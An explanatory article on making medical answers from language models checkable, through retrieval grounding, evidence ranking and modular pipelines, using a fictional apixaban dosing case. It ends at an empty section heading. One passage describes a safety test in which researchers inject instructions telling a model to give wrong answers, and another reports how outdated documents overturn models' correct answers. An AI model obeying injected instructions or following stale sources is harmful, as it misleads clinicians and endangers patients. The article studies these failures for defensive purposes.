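# Retrieval grounding and modular pipelines for checkable medical answers from language models

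## What it takes to check a medical answer from a language model

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of writing. Clinicians use such models to look up medical knowledge, such as drug interactions, and to summarise a patient's record, for example when drafting a discharge letter. Some of the output is wrong but reads as smoothly as the rest, so a clinician has to check an answer before acting on it.

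Two designs are meant to make medical answers easier to check. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document collection and adds the passages it finds to the language model's input, and the model cites them in its answer. In a modular pipeline, developers replace the single call to a model with separate steps, each with a defined input and output, so that a reviewer can inspect what passes between them. Some argue that the quality of the model's own reasoning matters more than either design. Judging between these views first requires knowing how a model produces a sentence and what a reader must do to confirm it.

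### How a model comes to produce falsehoods

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical parameters, which training adjusts until the model's predictions fit the training text. A model's parametric knowledge is what it learned in training and can state without being given a document. This process doesn't include looking up facts, so the model generates a drug dose the same way it generates any other text.

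In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical explanation of these errors. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew the date. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts its explanation with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the patterns of a large text corpus. It compares writing a valid statement with the easier task of sorting ready-made statements into valid and invalid ones. It proves that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on the sorting task, minus two corrections. One correction shrinks when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as they do for birthdays. The other shrinks when the model is roughly calibrated, meaning that the probability it assigns to a group of statements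 matches how often such statements occur. A model has to memorise facts that follow no pattern, which is hard when a fact appears only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, the expected error rate on birthdays is at least 20%, even if the corpus contains no mistakes. By the same reasoning, a model is more likely to be wrong about the dosing threshold of a rarely prescribed drug than about the dose of aspirin.

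Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain, that is, to decline to answer when the evidence is insufficient. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstention. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the test instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has the expected score

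$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. At a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is nine points, and a model that is right 80% of the time on such questions would lose one point per answer on average. The argument covers models with a search tool as well: under ordinary grading, a guess still pays when the search turns up nothing decisive. It is an argument about incentives, though, and it leaves open how large a share of the errors the grading accounts for.

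### A dosing question

In a fictional example, a clinician wants to know the right dose of apixaban for an 82-year-old patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that allows clots to form and so raises the risk of stroke. Apixaban prevents clots but can also cause serious bleeding. The patient's latest serum creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, is 1.3 mg/dL. An old note in the record lists the patient's weight as 71 kg, and a recent note lists it as 58 kg.

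The official US label, the April 2025 revision of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, sets the dose at 5 mg twice daily for most patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation. The dose is 2.5 mg twice daily for those with at least two of three characteristics.

| Characteristic in the label | This patient | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Age 80 or over | 82 | Yes |
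| Body weight 60 kg or less | 71 kg in the old note, 58 kg in the recent note | No at 71 kg, yes at 58 kg |
| Serum creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more | 1.3 mg/dL | No |

The patient meets one criterion at 71 kg and two at 58 kg, so the dose is 5 mg at the higher weight and 2.5 mg at the lower. The dose given in the answer therefore depends on which note the weight comes from.

### False claims and unsupported claims

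A claim is a statement in an answer that a reader can check as true or false. Researchers use "hallucination" for different faults in claims. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, uses the term only for confident answers that are untrue. Kalai and colleagues also study falsehoods, but they mention another common definition, output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, count any misleading medical content, including invented facts about a patient. In one example, a physician checking a model's account of a published case marked an "irregular pulse" among the emergency department findings as inaccurate.

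Checking whether a medical claim is true is different from checking whether a passage supports it. A passage supports a claim if a reader could establish every part of the claim from that passage alone. A claim can therefore be true even when the passage cited for it doesn't support it, and a passage that contains an error can support a false claim.

Suppose an answer about the patient adds that apixaban can be taken with or without food, and cites section 2.1 of the FDA label, which contains the dosing rule. The claim is correct, since according to section 12.3 food does not affect how much of the drug reaches the bloodstream. But section 2.1 does not mention food, so the citation does not support the claim and gives a reader no reason to believe it.

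The opposite case arose with the drug's antidote. Section 5.2 of the same label describes andexanet alfa, a drug that reverses apixaban's effect, as available for adults. In December 2025 the FDA announced that the maker, AstraZeneca, would end US sales on December 22. FDA's *Update on the Safety of Andexxa by AstraZeneca* (2025) reports that thrombosis occurred in 14.6% of trial patients on the drug, against 6.9% of those on usual care, and that the agency judged the risks to outweigh the benefits. An answer written in January 2026 from the April 2025 label could therefore cite a genuine passage for the claim that the antidote was available. That claim would be false, except where hospitals had leftover stock. A reader who opened the citation would find the claim supported and would need a newer document to catch the mistake.

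### From a document collection to a cited answer

RAG supplies passages that a reader can use to check whether an answer is supported. *Graph-Aware Late Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedical Literature* (2026) divides the standard system into three stages. Indexing prepares the documents in advance, then retrieval and generation run for each question.

Indexing begins with a choice of documents. Medical systems draw on journal articles, guidelines and drug labels for knowledge about patients in general, and on the patient's own record for facts about that person. The apixaban question needs both, since the rule is in the label and the age, weight and creatinine are in the record. A new revision of a label replaces the old one, at least for anyone who fetches it, but a record keeps old notes beside new ones, so the notes giving the patient's weight as 71 kg and 58 kg are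 both genuine.

Next, software splits the documents into passages, or "chunks". According to *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026), long chunks carry more context along with irrelevant text, while short ones are easier to find but may lack the context a reader needs. The study uses a default length of 256 (presumably tokens) and compares three ways of splitting. The simplest produces chunks that do not overlap. The second, a sliding window, lets neighbouring chunks share a quarter of their length. The third searches over chunks of half the default length and returns the full-length chunk around each match.

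In the label's dosing rule, the words "at least two of the following characteristics" appear above the list of thresholds. If chunking separates the two, a model that receives only the chunk with the thresholds may lower the dose for a patient who meets a single criterion. *Graph-Aware Late Chunking* cites earlier work on clinical decision support in which cuts adapted to the text gave 87% accuracy, against 50% for chunks of fixed size.

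An embedding model, usually a separate neural network, then converts each chunk into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the same model converts it into a vector **q**, and the system compares **q** with the vector **d** of each chunk by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d}) = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert} = \frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

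The result ranges from −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions to 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. For example, if each vector had two numbers instead of hundreds, a question at (3, 4) and a chunk at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while a chunk at (4, −3) would score 0. The system sorts the chunks by this score.

Vector search helps when different words name the same concept. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine*, give the example of "cancer" and "neoplasm", which a keyword search would treat as unrelated. Keyword search is still common because it is fast and exact on specialised terms such as drug names, and many of the medical systems in their survey combine the two methods.

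Embedding models often fail to capture differences between numbers. For *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) built 1,000 test items, each with a question, such as which stocks have a price-earnings ratio above 200, and two answers that differ only in the figure. They tested whether 13 embedding models placed the correct answer closer to the question. Average accuracy was 54% across all number formats and 52.5% for two-digit whole numbers, where chance is 50%. The test sentences came from finance, so the exact figures may not carry over to clinical notes, although the paper uses a pair of blood-pressure readings to illustrate the danger. A search for the patient's weight could well give the 71 kg note and the 58 kg note almost the same score. Even an embedding that captured the figures perfectly would not identify the current weight, which depends on the notes' dates,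 so a designer has to build in a preference for recent notes.

Many systems re-rank the first results with a slower, more careful method. The system then passes the top *k* chunks to the language model with the question, where the designer fixes the number *k*. In the notation of He and colleagues, a retriever *R*(*q*, *K*) takes the question *q* and the knowledge sources *K* and returns a set of documents *D*. A re-ranking function *S*(*q*, *D*) reduces and reorders them to *D*′, and the model *G*(*q*, *D*′) generates the response. The model receives only the documents in *D*′, so if the recent note is left out, the model has only the old weight to use.

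To get citations, developers typically attach an identifier to each chunk and instruct the model to put it beside the claims that rest on that chunk. The model generates these identifiers token by token, like the rest of the answer. The basic design does not guarantee that a cited chunk supports the claim, or that the model used the chunk rather than its parametric knowledge. How often cited chunks support their claims has to be measured.

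### Three levels of checking

For the fictional patient, a system of this kind might produce the following answer:

> The apixaban dose is 5 mg twice daily because the patient meets only one of the three criteria for the lower dose (age 82). The patient weighs 71 kg and has a creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL. Sources: apixaban label, section 2.1; clinic note; laboratory report.

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's newsletter article, describes three levels of checking a medical answer from a language model. The reader first confirms that the cited sources exist and contain the information, then that the model interpreted them correctly, and finally that the conclusion follows from the combined evidence and suits the individual patient.

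The answer passes a check of its sources. Section 2.1 exists and contains the rule, the clinic note gives 71 kg, and the laboratory report gives 1.3 mg/dL. A reader with access to all three could confirm this in a few minutes.

Interpreting the rule takes some knowledge of the label. It applies to *nonvalvular* atrial fibrillation, but the record described here says only "atrial fibrillation". The reader therefore has to find out whether the patient has a condition such as a prosthetic heart valve, for which the FDA label does not recommend the drug. Section 2.1 also contains other regimens, including 2.5 mg twice daily after a hip or knee replacement, so an answer could quote a dose accurately but from the wrong paragraph. In this case the model applied the right paragraph and correctly counted one criterion for the patient, who weighs 71 kg.

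The answer fails the check of whether its conclusion fits the patient. The recent weight of 58 kg brings the count to two, so the label's dose is 2.5 mg. Every source the answer cites is genuine, but nothing in it points to the newer note. The reader can find the error only by searching the record for a document the answer left out. Ashoo warns that a recommendation can be wrong even when each citation is legitimate, and doubts that busy physicians have time to check this thoroughly.

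The same search has to cover the medication list. Ketoconazole, itraconazole and ritonavir raise apixaban levels, and the FDA label recommends halving a 5 mg dose for patients who take one of them. For patients already on 2.5 mg, it recommends avoiding the combination. Because weight helps determine the apixaban dose, a mistake about it would also affect the advice on interactions. Clarithromycin, an antibiotic, belongs to the same pharmacological class but needs no dose change. The label gives this exception in section 7.1, not in the dosing section. A 13 kg gap between two notes may reflect real weight loss or a typing error, and a clinician can find out which by weighing the patient again.

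## The case for answering from retrieved sources

Retrieval puts medical knowledge into documents that people can read, choose and replace. A pharmacist could open a page on apixaban and correct it, which they couldn't do with what a language model learned in training.

Zakka, Chaurasia and colleagues at Stanford made this case early, in *Almanac* (2023), which describes a system of the same name. They argue that a model answering from parametric knowledge is reliable only if correct information outweighed misinformation in its training data, and that this is a poor assumption when guidelines keep changing. Repeatedly retraining a model with billions of parameters soon becomes prohibitively expensive.

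Medical conclusions change often enough that systems answering medical questions need updating. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) draws its questions from systematic reviews, which gather the research on a question and judge it as a whole. Of 1,535 questions, 512 had received a different verdict in a later review. With retrieval, updating the system means changing a file. A hospital could have added the FDA's notice about apixaban's antidote to its collection on the day the notice appeared, and the next answer about reversing the drug could have drawn on it.

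The hospital also decides what goes into the collection. It can include its own antibiotic guideline, which reflects the bacteria its laboratory finds, and leave out websites it doesn't trust. The committee that approves the hospital's guidelines then has some control over the answers.

Citations let a clinician check an answer without relying on the model. US law makes this one of the conditions for exempting decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. When an answer is wrong, citations also help the system's maintainer find out whether the right document was missing or out of date, the search failed to find it, or the model misread it. Replacing an outdated document corrects the source for every later question on the subject. Tracing errors this way assumes that the model used the passage it cites.

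### Almanac and what followed

Almanac's browser fetched articles from a fixed list of websites. *A Review of Large Language Models in Medical Education, Clinical Decision Support* lists Almanac's sources as UpToDate, a clinical reference work, and PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. Software split the articles into chunks of up to 1,000 tokens, and a chunk reached the language model only if its similarity to the question passed a threshold of 0.83. If no chunk did, the model was prompted to reply that it had too little information to answer. The system also had a calculator for clinical risk scores.

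The team compared Almanac with the March 2023 version of ChatGPT on 130 questions, and physicians rated the answers in their own specialties. Almanac scored 18 percentage points higher on factuality on average, with the largest gap in cardiology (91% against 69%). But the factuality rating also depended on whether an answer gave a valid source, and ChatGPT gave correct sources only 56% of the time, so some of the gain may reflect better citations rather than truer statements. The difference in completeness was not statistically significant. The physicians preferred ChatGPT's answers 57% of the time, which the team attributed to training that makes its prose sound more human.

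In one safety test, the researchers added instructions meant to disrupt the model's answers, such as an order to give a wrong answer. Almanac handled 95% of these cases safely and ChatGPT handled none. The added text had lowered the similarity between the question and the articles below the threshold, so Almanac abstained. In a second test, they deleted key words from five patient descriptions, and both systems failed every time. Searching the medical literature does not reveal that a fact about the patient is missing, just as nothing in the apixaban answer showed that the patient had a newer weight on record.

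*Almanac* (Zakka, Shad and colleagues, 2024), the published study, was larger. Ten clinicians compared the system with ChatGPT-4, Bing and Bard on 314 questions from nine specialties. This time Almanac did better on completeness and user preference as well as factuality and resistance to derailment. It gave correct citations for 91% of the questions and fell short where the model relied on its own knowledge. All the models in these comparisons are now obsolete, so the results are evidence that the design could work, but little evidence of how much retrieval adds to a current model.

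Other systems soon used the same basic design. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions* (2024) lists Clinfo.ai, an open-source application that answers from PubMed articles; MedRAG, a toolkit for comparing retrieval methods; and two commercial products, OpenEvidence and ChatRWD. Most medical systems at that time searched once per question, and the paper proposes letting the model send more queries after the first results come back. Prof. Valmed was the first chatbot built on a language model to carry the CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the EU. *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology* tested it on 130 neurology questions, each asked four times. Raters judged 76.2% of the answers correct, 14.6% inaccurate and 6.9% wrong, and the chatbot declined to answer in the remaining cases.

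### How widely clinicians use such tools

OpenEvidence's tool, which answers clinicians' questions with references to papers and guidelines, has brought the design into everyday practice in the United States. In October 2026, researchers from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital published a study in *JAMA* of the tool's use. They examined 271 million queries from 952,008 clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*. Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265, and the average number of queries per user rose from 18 to 39.5 a month.

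Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 38.8 million queries, 33.1% of physicians' questions concerned treatment and management, including the choice and dose of drugs, while 13.9% concerned diagnosis. The share of questions outside the physician's own field ranged from 35% among cancer and blood specialists to 88% among emergency physicians. Good citations are more valuable when physicians ask about other fields, but many may not know the literature there well enough to notice that an important trial is missing.

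Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the de-identified data but did not fund the work. OpenEvidence (2026) also lists *JAMA* among its content partners. Outsiders can't easily recount the queries, but the growth is so large that moderate errors in the count would hardly change the conclusion.

Heavy use does not show that the answers are right. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026) faults the founder, Daniel Nadler, for responding to a critical evaluation by pointing to how many physicians use and trust the tool. The article also notes that the company depends on advertising revenue and that it left the EU and the UK this year, citing the EU's AI Act.

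The references that OpenEvidence returns seem to be real. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations from its answers to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated, and most of the cited sources were recent and came from high-impact journals. They did not check whether the references supported the claims.

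### When old evidence outnumbers new

A real, relevant paper can still recommend a treatment that doctors have since abandoned. Doctors call it a medical reversal when rigorous research finds that an accepted treatment is no better than what it replaced, or worse. A vector search may give a paper in favour of a treatment almost the same score as a trial that discredits it, because both are about the same subject.

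Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic*, a guest essay by the student Alex Knapp, uses the example of stable angina, chest pain that typically comes with exertion when a coronary artery has narrowed. For years, opening the artery, usually with a stent, seemed the obvious treatment. The COURAGE trial challenged that assumption, and the ISCHEMIA trial later added evidence against it. But in the years just after COURAGE, a search on stable angina would have returned more papers for stenting than against it, because the older papers were still in the literature.

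Some simple arithmetic shows how much the numbers matter. Suppose a collection holds 40 papers that favour stents and two trials that count against them, all equally similar to the question, and the system passes five to the model. If the ranking among them is effectively random, the chance that it leaves out both trials is

$$\frac{\binom{40}{5}}{\binom{42}{5}} = \frac{37\times 36}{42\times 41} \approx 0.77.$$

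In about three cases out of four, the model would receive no sign of a dispute. Even when a trial with conflicting results reaches the model, the answer may not mention it. In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfali and Östling placed three incompatible statements in long documents on general subjects. The models almost always confidently picked one instead of signalling uncertainty, and they favoured statements that appeared repeatedly.

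Knapp's essay also cites *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) as showing that contradictory documents cut accuracy by up to 20%, but the evidence is weaker than that. The researchers took standard questions from official Australian patient leaflets for 1,476 medicines and had five fairly small models answer them from sets of five PubMed abstracts. One set contained the abstracts that ranked highest for the question, another those that most contradicted the rest, and a third those that contradicted the rest least. The main score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words an answer shares with the leaflet, so an answer can score lower and still be just as correct.

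The paper reports that this score fell by an average of 18.2% when the contradictory set replaced the highest-ranking one, but the scores in its results table give an average of about 12%, and 20% for the worst model. With the *least* contradictory abstracts, the score still fell by about 9% on average. Neither set was selected by relevance, so poorer relevance probably explains much of the loss, and the effect left for contradiction itself is small.

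Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, provide much stronger evidence for the objection. They assembled 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, 87 of them medical. They asked each model the question without any document, then gave the models that had answered correctly one genuine but outdated piece of evidence. With no instruction to trust it, Llama models switched to a wrong answer in 30% of cases and Qwen models in 37%. When the prompt told them to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Even the more capable GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right.

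When given an up-to-date document instead, the four open models tested across all fields followed it in 97 to 100% of trials. This readiness to follow a document makes it possible to update a system by changing its files, but it also makes an old file dangerous. A working system would usually give the model several passages, some of them perhaps current, so the rates in practice may well be lower than with a single document.

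### Weighting and grading the evidence

Defenders of retrieval reply that nothing obliges a system to rank by similarity alone. Knapp proposes giving extra weight to recent work, to stronger study designs and larger samples, and to credible sources. A bonus for recency is easy to add. Javadi and colleagues, for example, ranked their abstracts by

$$S = 0.7\,M + 0.3\,\tau,$$

where *M* rewards similarity to the question and penalises overlap with other abstracts, and *τ* runs from 0 for the oldest candidate to 1 for the newest. An old paper with an *M* of 0.40 would score 0.28, while a brand-new one with an *M* of 0.30 would score 0.51. The formula lifts a new trial above the older literature, but it does the same for a new paper of poor quality or only loose relevance.

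In Ahmed and colleagues' main tests, outdated documents overturned between 17% and 91% of correct answers, depending on the model and the field. The researchers also tested a fixed ranking that combined relevance, recency and signs that a later document had replaced an earlier one. Where the dates were accurate, this ranking reduced the share of overturned answers by a modest 4.6 to 10 percentage points.

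In 50 cases, the researchers showed models the same old evidence at two dates, one before the advice lapsed and one after. The dates alone changed the answers little. When a small table gave an explicit end date for the advice, the largest Qwen and Llama models switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Smaller models improved less.

Someone has to supply that end date, which is feasible for a drug label or a guideline that a newer edition replaces. Ahmed and colleagues chose cases where official sources made the date clear. Stents for stable angina had no such date, because the COURAGE trial started a debate that took years to settle.

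The ranking can also take study design and quality into account. *META-RAG* (2025) borrows from meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of studies, and re-ranks papers by how reliable they are, how well they agree with one another and whether their results apply to the patient. Ranking by agreement can be a problem just after a reversal, because the trial that is right may be the one that disagrees. Developers can also remove retracted papers, which journals have withdrawn because of serious error or misconduct. This guards against bad research but does little about reversals, since most of the older papers on stents were honest work that nobody had reason to retract.

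Another reply is to show the reader how strong the evidence is. Experts warned NBC News that OpenEvidence sometimes overstates conclusions from limited studies, according to Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*. In July 2026 the company launched EvidenceGrade, which grades the papers behind an answer. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*, the software first checks whether a question depends on a claim that evidence could settle, and skips requests such as definitions and summaries. It then rates each cited paper for quality, certainty and relevance, from A for rigorous systematic reviews to D for evidence such as animal studies.

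OpenEvidence (2026) argues that how trustworthy an answer is depends on the strength of the evidence behind it, and that grading evidence openly is better than having reviewers approve answers privately. It notes that EvidenceGrade builds on GRADE, the method that Cochrane and the World Health Organization use. But GRADE rates the certainty of a body of evidence about an outcome, while EvidenceGrade, as TechTarget describes it, grades each paper separately.

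For now, only the company vouches for the accuracy of the grades. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven evaluations of the tool, covers research up to January 2026, before the grades were introduced. Outsiders can't inspect the method either, because the architectures of such commercial tools are not public, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. Independent tests would also be useful because TechTarget, citing the news outlet STAT, reports that OpenEvidence supplied the data and paid the respondents for a favourable preprint without disclosing its role.

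Research on other models suggests that grading evidence is hard. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 openly available models to state how strong the evidence was for clinical claims, and they did no better than chance. Those models saw only the claim, while EvidenceGrade has a paper to assess, so the result does not apply directly to it. His data also show that a claim can have a high evidence grade and still be wrong. They include 395 practices that trials later overturned, and nearly all of these have a high grade for the evidence that once supported them.

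A grade also appears only beside papers the search found. In the stent example, an answer could cite five well-graded papers in favour of the procedure without mentioning COURAGE.

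## The case for splitting the work into inspectable steps

A reader of the answer about stents sees only the papers it cites. A modular pipeline can keep the full list of search results and the shorter list of papers given to the language model, so a reviewer can look for the COURAGE trial in both. If the trial is in neither list, the search missed it. If it is only in the search results, a filter removed it.

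The argument for giving each step a single job is that someone can then judge its result on its own. This result, called an intermediate output, is passed to the next step and might be a search query, a list of passages or an extracted lab value. A nurse can compare an extracted weight with the record without knowing how to dose apixaban, and a programmer can test a dosing rule without seeing a patient. In *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis of Colonoscopy and Histopathology*, Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues (2026) object to systems that have a model produce the final recommendation in a single step, because clinicians then have no intermediate outputs to review.

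### The usual steps

Medical pipelines typically combine some of the steps below. A language model usually does the rewriting, extraction and drafting, while search software does the retrieval and ordinary code applies the rule.

| Step | Input | Output | A possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the question | The clinician's wording | One or more search queries | Compare the drug, condition and patient group in the queries with those in the question |
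| Retrieval | The queries | A ranked list of passages | For test questions, count how many passages chosen by experts appear in the list |
| Filtering | The ranked list | The few passages the model will see | Look for relevant passages among those removed |
| Extracting patient facts | The patient's record | Fields with a value, unit, date and source note | Compare each field with a clinician's reading of the record |
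| Applying a rule or calculator | The fields | A dose, score or category | Run the code on cases with known answers |
| Drafting | The question, passages, fields and result of the rule | An answer with citations | Compare the dose in the text with the dose from the rule |
| Checking claims | Each claim and its cited passage | A label such as "supported" or "no evidence" | Compare the labels with those of experts |

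Some of these tests need experts to label a set of cases before the system goes into use, but others can run on every answer. A few lines of code can confirm that a weight is plausible, that it appears in the note cited as its source, and that the dose in the draft matches the one the rule produced.

Developers can also change one step without changing the others. Zecevic and colleagues keep their guideline rules separate from the language model for this reason, so a new edition of the guideline requires changes only to the rules.

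### The apixaban dose, step by step

Suppose the clinician asks such a pipeline for the apixaban dose of the 82-year-old patient. The model rewrites the question as "apixaban dose reduction criteria nonvalvular atrial fibrillation". A reviewer who reads the query can already spot an assumption, since the record says only "atrial fibrillation". Retrieval finds the dosing section of the FDA label, and the filter passes it on. The extraction step then fills in these fields (the dates, like the patient, are fictional):

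| Field | Value | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 82 years | 21 September 2026 | Date of birth in the record |
| Weight | 71 kg | 12 March 2023 | Clinic note |
| Serum creatinine | 1.3 mg/dL | 21 September 2026 | Laboratory report |

Code now applies the label's rule to the age *a*, the weight *w* in kilograms and the creatinine *c* in mg/dL. Each bracket counts as 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't:

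$$n = [a \ge 80] + [w \le 60] + [c \ge 1.5]$$

The dose is 2.5 mg twice daily if *n* is at least 2, and 5 mg twice daily otherwise. The extraction step picked the old weight, so *n* is 1 instead of 2 and the code returns 5 mg instead of 2.5 mg.

Every later step works as intended. The draft gives 5 mg with correct citations, so it passes the claim check. The error is visible in the table of extracted fields, which shows that the weight was recorded three and a half years before the creatinine. The finished answer cites a "clinic note" without a date, so its reader cannot tell that the weight is old.

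A better extraction step would list every weight in the record with its date. The code could then apply the rule to each weight and, because 71 kg and 58 kg lead to different doses, prompt the clinician to confirm the current one. But if someone had copied the old weight into a new note, the table would show 71 kg with a recent date, and the reviewer would have no reason to suspect it.

The rule itself is easy to test. All three of the label's thresholds include the boundary value, so a patient aged exactly 80 who weighs exactly 60 kg should get 2.5 mg. If the code has "<" instead of "≤" for weight, it will return 5 mg, and the programmer can correct the mistake for every future patient. The code will also return 5 mg if this patient's weight is missing and it counts the criterion as unmet. Returning no dose is safer, because the correct dose for this patient depends on the weight.

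### Leaving the rule to ordinary code

A language model could also read the label and count the criteria itself, but code gives the same result for the same input every time. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters with a system called MedDEx. A model reads the record and fills in fields, code follows the guideline's decision tree, and the model writes up the plan. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped draft the code, which the researchers then tested and reviewed by hand.

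One experiment on lung cancer gave a model and the code the same patient facts and the correct cancer stage, then tested which of nine guideline scenarios each chose. The code matched the scenario in the clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases. The model's best result was 59.5%, with the guideline's entry rules copied into its prompt. Asking it to reason step by step gave 58.3%, and adding nine worked examples lowered the figure to 35.4%. The gap was widest for cancers that had spread, where the code scored 86.8% and the best prompt 52.1%.

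The study used only small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a larger model may well make fewer such mistakes. MedDEx's advantage also depends on the task. On a multiple-choice benchmark where several options could remain open after the rules had run, it beat the best alternative by less than half a percentage point. Lu and colleagues conclude that code is the better choice when a decision procedure is already written down and people can name and check the facts it needs.

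Colonoscopy follow-up meets that description. After removing polyps from the bowel, doctors decide when the patient should have another examination based on the number, size and type of the polyps. UK guidelines set out the rules, but compliance ranged from 66.2% to 86.5% in studies cited by Zecevic and colleagues. Lapses often occur because nobody updates the interval once the pathology results arrive.

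Their system takes the colonoscopy report and the laboratory's report on the tissue samples, which arrive in separate containers called pots. It runs Phi-4, an openly available Microsoft model, on the hospital's own hardware. Over four prompts in sequence, the model splits the laboratory report by pot, attaches the matching colonoscopy findings, puts each pot into a fixed format and extracts the details the guideline needs. Code then raises an alert for any cancer, discards samples that aren't polyps and adds up the rest. The code, rather than the model, makes the recommendation, such as "no surveillance" or "3-year surveillance".

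Because the steps are separate, the researchers could score the extraction as well as the recommendation. Across 215 pots from 100 procedures at a London hospital trust, the model correctly extracted the specimen type in 99.5%, the location and the diagnosis in 98.1% each, and the completeness of polyp removal in 94.9%. The final recommendation was correct for 96% of 100 procedures at the same trust and 93% of 100 at a second trust near Birmingham. An audit of 127 patients compared the tool with routine scheduling and suggested that it would mainly help patients whose follow-up was due sooner than planned.

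The second trust did not share patients' ages. When the age is missing, the code skips the conditions that depend on it and applies the rest of the guideline. That let the test go ahead, but in routine use a clinician would need to know that the recommendation ignores age. *A Digital Health Approach to Improve Compliance With Surveillance Colonoscopy Guidelines*, the protocol for an Australian trial, plans for such gaps. Its developers will freeze the rules, track their versions, and spell out how the code handles conflicting rules and unusual cases. Sites in the trial will switch to the new system at different times, in a stepped-wedge design.

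### VerifAI and the value of testing each part

Most questions about the medical literature can't be answered by encoding a rule. *VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that answers them with three modules. A search module covers about 25.5 million PubMed abstracts and ranks them by a score that weights keyword matches at 0.7 and similarity of meaning at 0.3. It passes ten abstracts to a small language model, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on 9,075 questions with referenced answers. The model writes an answer and cites an abstract's PubMed number after each claim. A verifier then labels each claim by whether the cited abstract supports it, contradicts it or has no evidence about it.

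Supported sentences in the answer appear in green, partly supported ones in orange, contradictions in red and sentences without a reference in grey. When users point at a sentence, they see its label, the cited abstract and the closest sentence in that abstract, so they can overrule a label that looks wrong.

The extra training improved the writing module. On 908 test questions, the original Mistral model left out references in 18.2% of its answers and invented 26 PubMed IDs. The trained version left them out in 0.6% and invented three IDs.

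To test the whole pipeline, the team took 178 questions from BioASQ, a collection in which experts have written an answer to each question and chosen the relevant abstracts. Each of the 178 questions had exactly ten. VerifAI's search found about a quarter of the relevant abstracts on average, and for 42 questions it found none. The model then answered every question twice, once from the experts' abstracts and once from those the search had found. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each answer reached the same conclusion as the experts' answer.

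| Type of question | Same conclusion, experts' abstracts | Same conclusion, VerifAI's search |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 82% | 82% |
| A single fact | 86% | 73% |
| A summary | 74% | 69% |
| A list | 83% | 53% |
| All 178 | 81% | 71% |

A developer can use this comparison to decide which module to improve. A perfect search would add about ten points overall and thirty on lists, but almost a fifth of the conclusions would still differ from the experts', because the writing module makes mistakes even when it has the right abstracts. Testing only the finished answers would have given just the 71% figure.

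On 122 expert-labelled pairs of claims and abstracts, a nearly identical version of the verifier had an F1 score of 0.82 for detecting contradictions. F1 combines the share of contradictions found with the share of alarms that are right, and its maximum is 1. Inside the pipeline, the score fell to between 0.12 and 0.24. The true figure is uncertain because contradictions were rare there and the reference labels came from GPT-4 and GPT-4o instead of experts. Even so, a drop this large shows that a module's good score on a prepared test set may not carry over to the text it processes in use.

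### Lung cancer without a settled rule

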